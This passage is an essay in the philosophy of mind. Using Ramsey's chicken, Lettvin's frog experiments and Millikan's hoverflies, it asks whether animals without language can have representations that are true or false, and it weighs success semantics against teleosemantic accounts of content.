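# Truth and Representation in Goal-Directed Agents Without Language

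## Truth conditions, accuracy and goal-directed agents

Philosophers and scientists who study minds disagree about whether anything could be true or false before there was language. Sentences are the clearest examples of things that are true or false, and most animals have none. Yet animals make what look like mistakes. Suppose a rat has found food at the end of the left arm of a maze every day for a week. An experimenter removes the food overnight, and in the morning the rat runs down the left arm and finds nothing.

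Movements are neither true nor false, but the rat may have had an inner record that wrongly placed food in the left arm. Or it may only have had a habit that led to food for a week and then stopped working, in which case nothing was false. A less obvious possibility is that the inner record showed only that food had been in the left arm the day before. In that case the record was true, and the problem was relying on it. Watching one run can't show which explanation is right, because the run looks the same in all three cases.

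### Representation, content and error

A *representation* is an inner state or signal that stands for something and guides behaviour on that basis. Its *content* is how it presents the world. In the rat's case, the content may be that there is food at the end of the left arm. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a representation presents the world inaccurately.

Many things carry information without being able to misrepresent. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "natural meaning" for the significance of reliable signs such as dark clouds and deer tracks (Bar-On 2019, *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*). Dark clouds regularly occur with rain, a relation philosophers call *covariation*, but if no rain comes, the clouds have not made a mistake. Likewise, if the rat's inner state merely covaried with food, an empty arm would be an exception to a regularity rather than a misrepresentation. Misrepresentation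 matters so much in the debate because, as Heck points out in *Against Disquotation*, the possibility of it seems to be why we need a notion of content at all; otherwise correlations would be enough.

The rat is also a *goal-directed agent*, a system that adjusts its behaviour to bring about certain outcomes in varying circumstances. If a barrier blocks the usual path, the rat looks for another way to the food. This flexibility is some reason to think the rat has a *world model*, an inner structure that lets an agent predict what will happen around it, including in response to its actions, though a large enough stock of habits might produce the same detours.

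Having a goal differs from having an internal state that is true or false. If the rat wants food and finds an empty arm, its desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief ought to match the world, whereas an agent with a desire tries to make the world match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* draws a similar distinction. A belief is true or false because its content is, while a desire may have content that is true or false even though the desire itself is neither. Showing that an animal pursues a goal is therefore not enough to show that it has anything like a belief about how to achieve it.

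### A sentence and a slightly wrong map

A *truth condition* is how the world must be for a representation to be true, where true and false are the only options. For example, "The well is north of the farm" is false if the well is south of the farm, however far south it is. An *accuracy condition* is how the world must be for a representation to be correct, where correctness may come in degrees. A map that puts the well ten metres too far east and gets everything else right is slightly wrong, and one that puts it a hundred metres too far east is worse. Calling both maps "false" seems to leave out this difference in degree.

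How deep this difference goes is a matter of dispute in the philosophy of perception. Crane, in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, accepts that experiences represent the world and that they can be accurate or inaccurate, but denies that this gives them the sort of content that is true or false. Kalpokas (2020), in *Perception as a propositional attitude*, lays out Crane's reasons and answers them. Accuracy admits of degrees and truth does not. One can negate what a sentence expresses, or join it to something else with "or", and one cannot do this to a picture. A sentence may describe what a picture shows, but that does not turn the picture into something sentence-like. Kalpokas replies that descriptions in words are also more or less accurate, depending on how many true propositions they include, and that the accuracy of a picture could be the same sort of thing. (A *proposition*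 is what someone believes or says, and what is true or false, whatever words they use.)

The reply works well for a map with thirty-nine wells in the right place and one in the wrong place, but less well for the ten-metre error. Both bad maps put the well in the wrong place, so on a simple count each contains one falsehood. Ranking them requires further propositions, such as that the well lies within fifty metres of the mark, and it is not clear what in the map determines which ones to add.

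Heck regards the choice between "truth conditions" and "accuracy conditions" as a fine point of English usage. That seems right for many purposes, since a representation with either can misrepresent. But the choice matters when someone argues from an animal's errors that it has beliefs of the kind that sentences express. A rat could be inaccurate about where the food is without being in any state that is simply true or false, as a sentence is. One could count the rat's record of the location as true if it brings the rat close enough to smell the food, but that threshold comes from the task, and someone would still have to show that it is part of the record's content.

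### Four things "truth before language" can mean

The claim that there was truth before language is ambiguous. It may mean only that facts obtained before there were thinkers, which one can accept while denying that anything was true at the time. As Edward Perez explains, the philosopher Jeffrey King holds that nothing was true or false before language, although the world was already a certain way. On King's view, it is true now that matter existed just after the big bang.

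A more contentious claim is that some creatures without language had inner states that were true or false, as the rat's record of the food might be. This does not follow from the existence of facts, because there can be facts that nothing represents.

Someone may also mean that some of these creatures could detect their own errors. A creature can be wrong without this ability; it may starve at the wrong end of the maze without receiving any sign of its error. A change in behaviour does not always show that a creature has the ability, since a rat that slowly stops visiting the left arm may simply be losing a habit. A rat that searches around the empty dish and then goes to another place where it once found food gives better, though still inconclusive, evidence that it has registered a mismatch between what it expected and what it found.

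Last, the claim may be that some creatures had the *concept of truth*, an understanding that a belief may be right or wrong. Soames (2023), in *Cognitive Propositions*, argues that this requires the ability to attend to one's own acts of thinking and tell them apart, which humans have and some simpler agents lack. On Soames's view, a creature without this ability can still have thoughts that are true or false. Donald Davidson denied this. Bar-On reports him as holding that nobody can believe something without knowing that the belief may be wrong.

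Arguments about animals and artificial agents mostly concern whether their inner states can be true or false and whether they can detect their own errors. The age of the universe is irrelevant to both questions. An agent's lack of a concept of truth is relevant only if Davidson's argument, or a similar one, is right.

### What could be true without a sentence

If the rat has no sentences, something else has to be true or false, usually a proposition or an inner state that has a proposition as its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a proposition as an abstract entity that determines a truth condition, and adds that there is little agreement about what propositions are like beyond that. The disagreement matters because only some accounts allow a creature without language to have states with propositions as their contents.

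On the oldest of these accounts, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, propositions exist independently of minds and languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* names Trenton Merricks as a recent defender. Merricks holds that propositions exist necessarily and represent the world by their nature, and that nothing explains why they represent it. If so, there were truths long before there was language. But the proposition that there is food in the left arm would exist whether or not any rat did, so its existence doesn't explain what connects it to the state in this rat's head.

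King thinks that such propositions would be a mystery, and that truth conditions must come from something people do. King (2012), in *Propositional unity*, uses the example "Michael swims". English speakers treat the grammatical relation between the two words as ascribing swimming to Michael, but speakers of another language could count the same sentence true just when Michael does not swim. The proposition that Michael swims is then, roughly, the more general fact that some language has words for Michael and for swimming, standing in a relation that ascribes swimming to Michael. German speakers have access to the same fact through "Michael schwimmt". This fact is different from the fact of Michael's swimming, so if Michael does not swim, the proposition still exists but is false.

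It follows that without language there are no propositions, and so no beliefs in the ordinary sense. King allows that our ancestors before language, and probably many animals today, have proto-beliefs and proto-intentions, which lack propositional content. Perez objects that language might never have existed, yet on King's view the proposition that language does not exist could never have been true, because it would need a language to exist. Perez also objects that King says very little about what proto-beliefs are like, though they must have been enough for creatures to attach the first words to things and develop the beginnings of grammar. This second objection seems more serious for the rat. If a proto-belief about food can be wrong, it already has some sort of content, perhaps with an accuracy condition. If it can't be wrong, it is hard to see how it could have helped anyone to mean something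 by a word.

Scott Soames agrees with King that propositions represent only because agents do, but does not think that the agents need a language. In *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, Soames (2023) starts from *predication*, which is taking something to be a certain way. Anyone who sees a ball as red predicates redness of it. The proposition that the ball is red is the type of event in which someone does this, and to entertain the proposition is to do it. The proposition is true if and only if the ball is the way anyone who does this represents it, namely red. Predication is usually automatic and unconscious, and need not involve words. According to *Reply to Schiffer and Caplan* (2023), perceiving, visualising and imagining are all ways of predicating. In Soames's example of a white poster under red light, a viewer's experience misrepresents the poster as red, whether or not the viewer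 believes it is red.

Simple agents can do a fair amount on this account. They can believe that something is not green without having any thoughts about propositions, by negating the property of being green and predicating the result. Soames can also deal with the remote past. A proposition can be true even if nobody has entertained it, and even if it does not exist, much as a person can be dead or admired without existing any longer. (A defender of King might try the same move against the first of Perez's objections.)

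On Soames's account, if the rat represents the left arm as containing food, it can be wrong about that without using sentences. But the account offers no way to tell whether the rat takes the arm to contain food or simply runs left when hungry, because Soames treats predication as basic and does not define it.

### What a deflationary view leaves open

On a *deflationary* view, all it takes for it to be true that snow is white is for snow to be white. Soames holds a view of this kind about propositions. On such a view, if the content of the rat's state is that there is food in the left arm, then the state is true just in case there is food there, and we need not look for a deeper relation called truth. But a deflationist still has to explain the hard part, which is what gives the state that content.

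A more radical version, *disquotationalism*, concerns sentences. It holds that to call "Snow is white" true is just to call snow white, and that this accounts for truth conditions as well. A rat's inner map is not a sentence that anybody understands, so the disquotationalist has to appeal to translation and count the map as correct if a true English sentence translates it. Heck objects that a rat's skill in a maze doesn't depend on English, since the rat would be just as skilled in a world without human languages. The disquotationalist may answer that the translation only indicates the facts that make it a good translation. In that case those facts explain the rat's skill, and Heck asks what they are, if not facts about what the map represents.

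Heck explains both what an agent does and why it fails by the content of its representations. In one example, a rat that knows a maze well runs into a wall after someone alters the maze, because its mental map still shows a door there. The map's content explains why the rat ran that way, and the map's error explains why it hit the wall. The philosopher Hartry Field hoped to explain behavior using only what a state *indicates*, meaning how the world tends to be when the agent is in that state. Heck replies with the example of a person who reliably overestimates height and believes that a 6-foot-2 object is 6 feet 4. The object has to go through a 6-foot-3 opening. The person's belief indicates an object that would fit, but the person will act on the belief that it won't.

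This is a good argument about people, who can report what height they have in mind. With a rat, an observer has to infer the content from behaviour and then use it to explain similar behaviour. That need not be circular, if the content predicts what the rat will do in new situations, but someone could still say that the map was useful or harmful without calling it true or false. Pesonen, for instance, proposes an account of conceptual representation based on inference and adequacy for purpose rather than truth conditions.

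The same three questions therefore come up for every creature or machine that philosophers have argued over, from Frank Ramsey's chicken to artificial agents trained only to reach goals. What fixes the content of its state? For the rat, it might be the week of rewards, the function of such states in rats generally, or whatever must be true for its run to succeed, and these may not agree. What would count as an error? If the content is that food was there yesterday, finding the arm empty today doesn't show an error. And does calling the state true or false explain anything that saying it helped or harmed the agent would not? There is little reason to call the state true or false if the rat runs left, finds nothing and keeps running left. There is more reason if the rat uses the same record to plan a new route when the old one is blocked, and goes wrong in just the way the record would lead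 one to expect.

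## Ramsey's chicken: truth conditions read from successful action

In his half of the symposium Ramsey and Moore (1927), *Facts and Propositions*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because eating one made it ill. He thought one could say that the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them for this reason. In this sense, the belief consists of parts of the chicken's behaviour. It is a belief about poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and not otherwise, since a chicken that avoids harmless caterpillars just misses a meal. Ramsey extended this to any actions that are useful if and only if some proposition p holds. Such actions "might be called a belief that p", and the belief is true if p.

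Ramsey's idea is an account of what gives a belief its truth condition, not a definition of truth as whatever is useful to believe, and Dokic and Engel (2004) treat it this way in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*. Ramsey did speak of his "pragmatist tendency", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* connects with his reading of Charles Peirce, but in the same paper he also took a deflationary view of truth. The difficult question for him was what makes a judgement the judgement that, say, Caesar was murdered, and usefulness was his tentative answer for chickens. A deflationist about truth can accept this answer, which offers the account of content that deflationism leaves out.

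Ramsey did not develop the chicken example further. He preferred to discuss beliefs that people express in words, or possibly in images or other symbols, and consciously assert or deny. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes him to be ruling out any extension of the idea to these symbolic beliefs. The passage makes a weaker claim, and Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, also doubt that Ramsey would have agreed. A few pages later, while discussing beliefs expressed in words, Ramsey wrote that the importance of beliefs lies in their causes and especially their effects.

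### Whyte's principle

In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, and philosophers now call the resulting theory *success semantics*. According to Whyte, whom Nanay quotes, a belief is true under whatever condition "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action" that the belief and the desire would jointly produce. So if a belief has the truth condition p, then whatever desire it combines with, the resulting action will fulfil the desire if p holds. (The truth condition has to be the least demanding condition of this kind. If food in the left arm guarantees success, so does food in the left arm on a Tuesday.)

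Ramsey took a belief to consist of actions, but Whyte took it to cause them. Foxall and Pinheiro report a criticism by José Luis Bermúdez, who pointed out that a set of actions cannot combine with a desire to produce an action. Whyte also replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of desires, which helps because the same belief can lead to very different actions. Someone who believes that a caterpillar is poisonous will leave it alone to stay well, but may pick it up to poison a rival. Both actions succeed if the caterpillar is poisonous. Dokic and Engel identify the truth condition with this constant state of the world rather than with the outcome, which changes with the desire.

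The principle applies only to full beliefs. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not may stay home to avoid a wet picnic. This works whether or not it rains, so we can't infer from its success that rain is the belief's truth condition. Dokic and Engel reply that a belief must have a content before anyone can assign it a degree, and that this content is the condition that would guarantee success if the agent believed it fully.

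A harder problem is that the principle relies on desires, whose contents also need explaining. Whyte proposed that a basic desire is for whatever outcome would make the desire go away and reinforce the behaviour that led to that outcome. A good imitation cherry might do both for someone who wants only real cherries, so Whyte added that the outcome must continue to satisfy the desire however much the agent's senses improve. The chicken is an easier case because, if it simply wants not to feel ill, it is hard to see what would count as an imitation of that.

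### One belief in three actions

Hardly any action comes from a single belief. Suppose Anna correctly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard but is wrong about where the cupboard is. She will not find the cookies, so the truth of her belief about them does not by itself guarantee success. The usual reply is to compare several actions that involve the same belief.

| What Anna wants | What she does | Partner belief | What guarantees success |
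|---|---|---|---|
| To eat a cookie | Goes to the kitchen | The cupboard is in the kitchen | The cookies are in the cupboard, and the cupboard is in the kitchen |
| To keep the cookies from her son | Turns the brass key in the cupboard door | The brass key locks the cupboard | The cookies are in the cupboard, and the brass key locks it |
| To have cookies on Friday without buying more | Leaves them off the shopping list | Nobody will eat them before Friday | The cookies are in the cupboard, and nobody will eat them before Friday |

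An observer who does not yet know what any of the four beliefs is about can start from the last column. One condition, that the cookies are in the cupboard, appears in every row, and each of the others appears once. The observer therefore assigns the common condition to the belief that took part in all three actions. The observer assigns contents to the partner beliefs in the same way, using further actions. For example, the belief about the brass key also contributes when Anna hides a present. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, but several equations that share unknowns may determine them all.

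Strictly, the three successes have slightly more in common than the cookies. Write c for the cookies' being in the cupboard and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the partner conditions. Success then requires

(c and p₁) or (c and p₂) or (c and p₃),

which is equivalent to

c and (p₁ or p₂ or p₃).

As the observer adds actions with other partner beliefs, the bracket gets longer and easier to satisfy, until it excludes almost nothing and c is left. But if every action also needs some further condition n, then n remains however many actions are added.

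Actions can also succeed by luck. González de Prado Salas's *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) describes a traveller who believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Whyte, and Dokic and Engel, answer that one action can succeed on a false belief, but that all the actions a belief could lead to will succeed only if the belief is true. The traveller would miss the train if they went by the station clock. This seems a fair answer, and it also deals with false beliefs that are useful only by chance.

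### Obstacles nobody thought of

In 1994 Robert Brandom objected that an agent can fail without having any false belief. Anna may be right about the cookies, the cupboard and the kitchen, but still fail because the cupboard is locked, a possibility she never considered. Dokic and Engel quote Brandom's remark that "ignorance is no less a threat than error". John Perry made a similar point about gravity. Someone who reached for a glass of water in space would end up with water all over their face, but it is implausible that everyone who reaches for a glass has a belief about the strength of gravity.

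Whyte's answer was that agents also have a *no-impediment belief*, a belief that nothing will get in the way. The locked door makes this belief false, so the failure is again due to a false belief. Nanay asks why we should think that Anna has such a belief. Even if she wouldn't have set out expecting to be stopped, that shows only that she didn't believe there was an obstacle, not that she believed there was none. And people often try things that they think may fail. If Anna needs only the belief that she has a chance, that belief can be true while the cupboard is locked, so it doesn't guarantee success. Whyte could instead define the no-impediment belief as whatever extra belief would guarantee success if it were true. True beliefs would then guarantee success only by definition, and Nanay concludes that this makes the principle vacuous.

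Dokic and Engel try to show that the agent holds the missing beliefs implicitly. They count a belief as implicit if the agent would be justified in forming it from her experience of acting, even if she has never considered it. Someone who drinks from a flask is in a position to know that the cap wasn't stuck and that the flask had no hole. González de Prado Salas replies that this justification comes from having succeeded. If the flask has a hole and the drinker stays thirsty, nothing in that experience justifies the belief that there was no hole. Yet the principle requires the drinker to have had a false belief in just this case. I see no way round this without a different definition of "implicit".

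González de Prado Salas also doubts Nanay's charge of vacuity. Even if each application of the principle is trivial once it includes a no-impediment belief, comparing applications might still isolate the content of an ordinary belief. His own objection is that the comparison never ends. A cook who believes that the water in a pot is boiling may put in fresh pasta, and will fail if the pasta is rotten. Comparing this with another action, such as using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, removes the condition about the pasta but adds the condition that the water not be very salty. Both actions would also fail if the air pressure were low or if someone knocked over the pot a second later. A third action may remove one of these conditions but share another. The problem is worse for animals and young children, who may use a given representation in only a few ways.

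These leftover conditions correspond to n in the formula above. One could exclude some of them by asking what the belief responds to, since boiling water affects the cook's eyes and an elbow that has yet to hit the pot does not. But then the belief's content would depend on its causes as well as on successful action.

Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics drops the guarantee of success. He holds that part of a representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on the representation succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. A bird catches an insect because of where the insect is, and an unforeseen gust that ruins the next attempt is no counterexample. González de Prado Salas objects that the bird also succeeds because of the state of the air, which someone studying its flight would mention and someone else would not. The explanation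 depends on who is asking, but what the bird represents presumably doesn't. Appealing to the conditions in which the bird's ancestors succeeded would introduce evolved function, which would make it a different theory.

### Nanay's action-guiding representations

Nanay rejects success semantics for beliefs but keeps it for the states that immediately precede and guide a movement, which he calls *pragmatic representations*. To pick up an apple, an agent has to represent its location, size and weight. Nanay argues that such states are not beliefs. People wearing goggles that shift everything to the left at first throw a basketball to the left of the basket, but get it in after some practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. While they relearn, they see the basket in front of them and their beliefs about it stay the same, so something other than a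 belief must be changing as their aim improves. Nanay thinks animals that chase prey or run from predators must have pragmatic representations too.

A correct pragmatic representation does not guarantee success, because the apple might explode at a touch. It only makes success more likely. If C is the condition under which the representation is correct, then

P(success | C) > P(success | not C),

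and this must hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Anna's belief about the cookies fails the test, since it is no help to her if she is wrong enough about the kitchen. Nanay adds a clause to pick out the right action. A representation that helps an agent to grasp an apple also helps with reaching for it, which is part of grasping, so the relevant action is the one that is not part of any larger action whose chances the representation improves in the same way.

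This gives pragmatic representations rather thin contents. If Judy slaps Archibald Leach, she slaps Cary Grant, who is the same man, and Nanay accepts that the same representation guides her hand under either name. It represents the position and orientation of a face, not whose face it is. Foxall and Pinheiro notice that Nanay also speaks of correctness where earlier writers spoke of truth, and that he gives no argument for the change. The change seems sensible, since a reach can be more or less accurate. Their main worry is that nobody could establish what such a representation represents without asking people about their beliefs. This seems too strict, and it would make the contents of animals' representations untestable. Nanay cites experiments in which an illusion misled people about the size of a poker chip but hardly affected how wide they opened their fingers to pick it up. Other researchers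 have questioned the conditions of these experiments, but measuring people's grip did not require them to describe it.

González de Prado Salas argues that Nanay's theory still cannot pick out the right content. He imagines a frog that represents an insect as being at a certain point and shoots its tongue there. The frog is more likely to succeed if the insect is at that point. But if the frog lives in the Northern Hemisphere, it is also more likely to succeed if the insect is in the Northern Hemisphere, and this is surely not what it represents. Choosing the condition that most raises the chance of success doesn't help, because the chance is higher still if the insect is at that point and there is no gust of wind. Or the frog may represent the insect only as somewhere in a region, and aim for the centre. It is then most likely to succeed if the insect is exactly at the centre, which is more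 specific than what it represents.

Another of his examples is less convincing. González de Prado Salas says that the frog's chances would also be higher if the insect were slightly to the right of the target point, since the tongue sometimes strays. Suppose a strike succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the insect is at the target point, 20 per cent of the time if it is slightly to the right, and never otherwise. If the insect is equally likely to be in any of a hundred places, the chance of success is 20 per cent when it is slightly to the right and under 1 per cent when it is not. But suppose the frog has good eyesight, so that the insect is at the target point 90 per cent of the time and slightly to the right 5 per cent of the time. Then the chance of success is still 20 per cent when the insect is slightly to the right, but about 76 per cent when it is not. González de Prado Salas would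 object that the 76 per cent depends on a further condition, that the insect is at the target point. But the chance of success when the insect is not slightly to the right always depends on where else it might be. The examples of the hemisphere and the wind don't depend on these figures, and they are enough to show that Nanay's definition needs something more.

### What exactly does the chicken believe?

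González de Prado Salas concedes that the success of an action does give a representation's truth condition if the representation's content is just that the action will succeed, for instance that one can drink from this glass. He allows that some animals' representations may be like this. The chicken would then believe only that avoiding these caterpillars will turn out well, not that they are poisonous.

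Bermúdez uses success semantics more ambitiously, to work out what animals think. He takes the content of an animal's belief to be its *utility condition*, the condition that would have to hold for the resulting action to satisfy the animal's desires. The content of a desire is whatever would satisfy it. Foxall and Pinheiro point out that an observer can test predictions made on this basis against the outcomes of the animal's actions. But Bermúdez found that existing versions of the theory leave much about the content of thoughts indeterminate. Suppose the caterpillars make chickens ill if and only if they contain a certain toxin. Avoiding them is then useful under the same conditions whether the chicken believes that they contain the toxin, cause illness or are bad to eat. The usefulness of avoiding them also doesn't show whether the chicken thinks of a caterpillar as a single thing that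 persists when out of sight, or only registers that there is something nasty here. Bermúdez therefore tries to establish which objects a creature can think about, and how it divides its surroundings into separate things.

Such differences matter with people. Ramsey pointed out that someone can be aware that Caesar died without knowing that he was murdered, although the death and the murder were one event. With the chicken, there may be no fact about which of the three beliefs it has. It can still be wrong, because all three are false if the caterpillars are harmless.

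### Explaining success by truth

In 1996, Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different worry, which applies even if every belief has a definite content. If a belief's truth condition is by definition what makes actions based on it succeed, then the natural explanation of why Anna got the cookies, that her belief about them was true, seems to mean only that the conditions for her success held. Fisher replies in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* that content can explain success, but only if a theory of content links the two.

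One reason to think the explanation isn't empty is that a belief's content comes from many actions, and the success to be explained may not be among them. Eating, locking and shopping were enough to work out what Anna's belief was about. If she later finds the cookies by touch during a power cut, the fact that they were in the cupboard explains a success we didn't use to work out what her belief was about.

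It is less clear that the explanation needs the word "true". Anna got the cookies because she believed that they were in the cupboard, and they were. *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* (Wrenn 2021) describes this paraphrase as the standard deflationist reply, and reports the criticism that such paraphrases lose the generality of the original explanation, which applies to true beliefs on any subject. Ramsey's rewriting of "he is always right" as "for all p, if he asserts p, then p" suggests a way to restore that generality. The explanation becomes that, for all p, people who act on the belief that p tend to succeed if p. This still depends partly on the content of the belief, so it doesn't help someone who hopes to do without content as well.

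As Ramsey describes it, the chicken uses its belief only to avoid the caterpillars. So saying that it stayed well because its belief was true adds almost nothing to saying that the caterpillars were poisonous and it left them alone.

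## The frog and the fly: truth conditions from biological function

Ramsey's chicken is wrong if the caterpillars are harmless, whatever exactly it believes. It is harder to say whether a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet has made a mistake. It has if its visual system represented the pellet as a fly or as food, but not if it represented only a small dark moving thing, which the pellet was. The frog has therefore become the usual test case for *teleosemantics*, the theory that content depends on the functions that selection or learning has given to a representation or to the systems that make and use it.

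### What the frog's eye responds to

The example goes back to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from fibres in the optic nerves of living frogs. They used magnets to move objects over the inner surface of a hemisphere placed in front of the frog's eye. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the eye does more than pass on a rough copy of the light that reaches it, so they also tried various shapes and things a frog might eat or flee from.

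They found four main groups of fibres. One responds to sharp edges whether or not they move, another to moving edges, and another to dimming. The fourth group, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects that move into their part of the visual field. These fibres do not respond to changes in the general lighting or to long straight edges. A dark square eight degrees wide produced no response when it entered edge first, but a good one when it entered corner first. There was also no response when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass from a frog's point of view. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

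This fits the way frogs hunt. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. A bit of dangled meat or any other small moving object will fool it.

The experiment shows less than philosophers sometimes assume. The frogs lay still under a moist cloth, so the recordings show what makes the fibres fire but not which fibres make a frog snap. Cells deeper in the frog's brain behaved differently from the fibres and responded to much larger areas. So the idea of a single signal passing from the eye to the tongue is a simplification. But the philosophical argument needs only some inner state that small dark moving things usually cause and that makes the frog snap. I will call this state the snap signal, a name that leaves open what it represents.

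### How function makes room for error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the *crude causal theory*, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fails because it counts anything that looks like an error as part of the content. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. The fox has caused a state of the kind that cats usually cause, so the theory implies that such states mean "a cat or a small fox" and that Joan is right. In the same way, once a pellet has caused the snap signal, the signal would mean "a fly or a pellet". Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

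A function is different, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. On the *etiological* theory of functions, which most teleosemanticists accept, hearts have this function because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts now. A thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind spread, even if they rarely have that effect. For example, the function of a sperm's tail is to get the sperm to an egg, though hardly any sperm reach one.

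Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses this idea to explain how there can be a standard that an animal's actual dispositions fail to meet. Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females, but they are so quick to react that they also chase pebbles and distant birds. A male turns by an amount that depends on where the target's image falls on his retina and how fast the image is moving, then accelerates along a line that would intercept a female of the usual size and speed. The mechanism that controls this manoeuvre spread because it brought males and females together. It also makes males conspicuous to predators and sends them after pebbles, but neither effect is its function.

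The frog has a similar history. Its ancestors' visual systems produced snap signals, their tongues shot out, and they caught insects often enough to help them leave descendants with the same kind of visual system and tongue. Snapping at pellets didn't help. So on some occasions the snap signal does what made such signals spread, and on others it doesn't. This difference does not depend on what causes the signal today. The standard is also purely descriptive. Saying that something has gone wrong when a frog swallows a pellet is like saying that something has gone wrong when a heart stops. It doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything about it.

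A male hoverfly that chases a pebble may follow the rule for turning perfectly and still not find a mate. The mechanism spread both because males followed the rule and because following it led them to females. Appealing to biological function doesn't settle which of these we should use to decide whether he has made an error.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Fred Dretske noticed this problem in 1986. He held that a representation's content is whatever it has the function of *indicating*, where a representation indicates something if it occurs only when that thing is present. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet in the right place will lead them up to their death. If their magnets have the function of indicating a lack of oxygen, this is misrepresentation, but if the function is to indicate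 the local direction of magnetic north, the magnets were correct. Dretske's solution was that representations have definite contents only in creatures that can go on learning new ways to detect the same thing, since no fixed list of cues then covers all the ways they might detect it. This would rule out content in innate sensory systems, and Dretske seems later to have dropped it as a general requirement.

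Millikan avoids the problem by starting from the receiver. In the frog, the visual system is the sender and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the receiver. To find the content of the signal between them, we first ask what the receiver did in the past that helped such receivers to spread, which was to get food into the frog. We then ask what had to be true for this to happen in the normal way, which is that there was food where and when the signal directed the strike. A snap signal for place *l* at time *t* therefore has the content that there is frog food at *l* at *t*. It could not have the content that a certain pattern of light is reaching the retina, because light does not feed a frog.

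Karen Neander started from the detector instead. Natural selection can only favour a system for responses the system makes, and a frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value. It responds to things that are small, dark and moving, so on Neander's theory that is what the snap signal represents. The eye also responds to patterns of light, but as a means of responding to objects, and Neander counted only the end as content. Her theory still allows for error, since frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

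Nicholas Agar combines Millikan's and Neander's answers, so that the signal represents small, dark, moving frog food. Manolo Martínez thinks it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which would be something like flies. Whether a given snap counts as a mistake can depend on which proposal is right.

| Content of the snap signal | Dark pellet | Small dark scrap of meat on a thread | Experimenter's hand |
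|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly there (Martínez) | False | False | False |
| There is frog food there (Millikan) | False | True | False |
| There is a small dark moving thing there (Neander) | True | True | False |
| There is small dark moving frog food there (Agar) | False | True | False |

Lettvin and colleagues wrote that dangled meat *fools* a frog. That wording fits the first row better than the second, but they were describing behaviour, not proposing a theory of content.

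Critics of Millikan say her theory makes contents too specific. A fly with a deadly infection did not help any frog survive, and neither did a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it. So perhaps the signal represents food that is free of infection and has no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the visual system would need access to some sign of this special kind of food, and that there is none. But the same reasoning may also rule out food as the content. Suppose 95 per cent of the small dark moving things around a pond are food, and 94 per cent are food without an infection. Then what the frog sees is almost as good a sign of uninfected food as of food, and Millikan needs to explain why only one of these is the content.

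Paul Pietroski objects that the theory can assign contents that have nothing to do with what a creature seems to notice. He imagines the kimu, colour-blind animals in which a mutation produces a pleasant inner state in response to red. They climb the nearest hill each morning to enjoy the red sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the inner state represents a place without snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would go and join them, and they might not recognise a snorf in front of them. Millikan accepts this result, and points out that something similar must be true of a tortoise if it represents that there is food in a certain direction, since nutritional value is invisible.

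Neander's theory handles the kimu more easily, since the inner state responds to red and therefore represents red. But under this theory, the most natural example of a frog's mistake is no longer a mistake. The theory also applies only to sensory representations. Tomorrow cannot cause today's thoughts about it, so Neander would need another account of those thoughts.

Jerry Fodor was more sceptical and argued that evolutionary history alone doesn't settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at small dark moving things. If all the flies in its habitat, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things helped the frog's ancestors equally. Millikan and Neander each have a way to choose between the two descriptions, but they choose differently, because Millikan looks at what helped the receiver and Neander at what the detector was sensitive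 to. Neander argued that the science of vision needs her choice, since researchers usually assume that an animal represents a thing's visible features before anything deeper, such as whether the thing is edible. Someone who wants to explain why frogs are well fed may prefer Millikan's choice.

Some philosophers accept that there is no single right answer. Karl Bergman compares the content of the frog's signal to that of a vague word such as "bald", and thinks this explains why the disagreement has lasted so long. Some cases are clear, just as some people are clearly bald. On every proposal, the signal is true of an ordinary fly and false of the experimenter's hand. This seems a reasonable view of a frog, but it means there is no fact about whether the signal is false of the pellet, which is the case that first made people think frogs make mistakes.

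### A frog without ancestors

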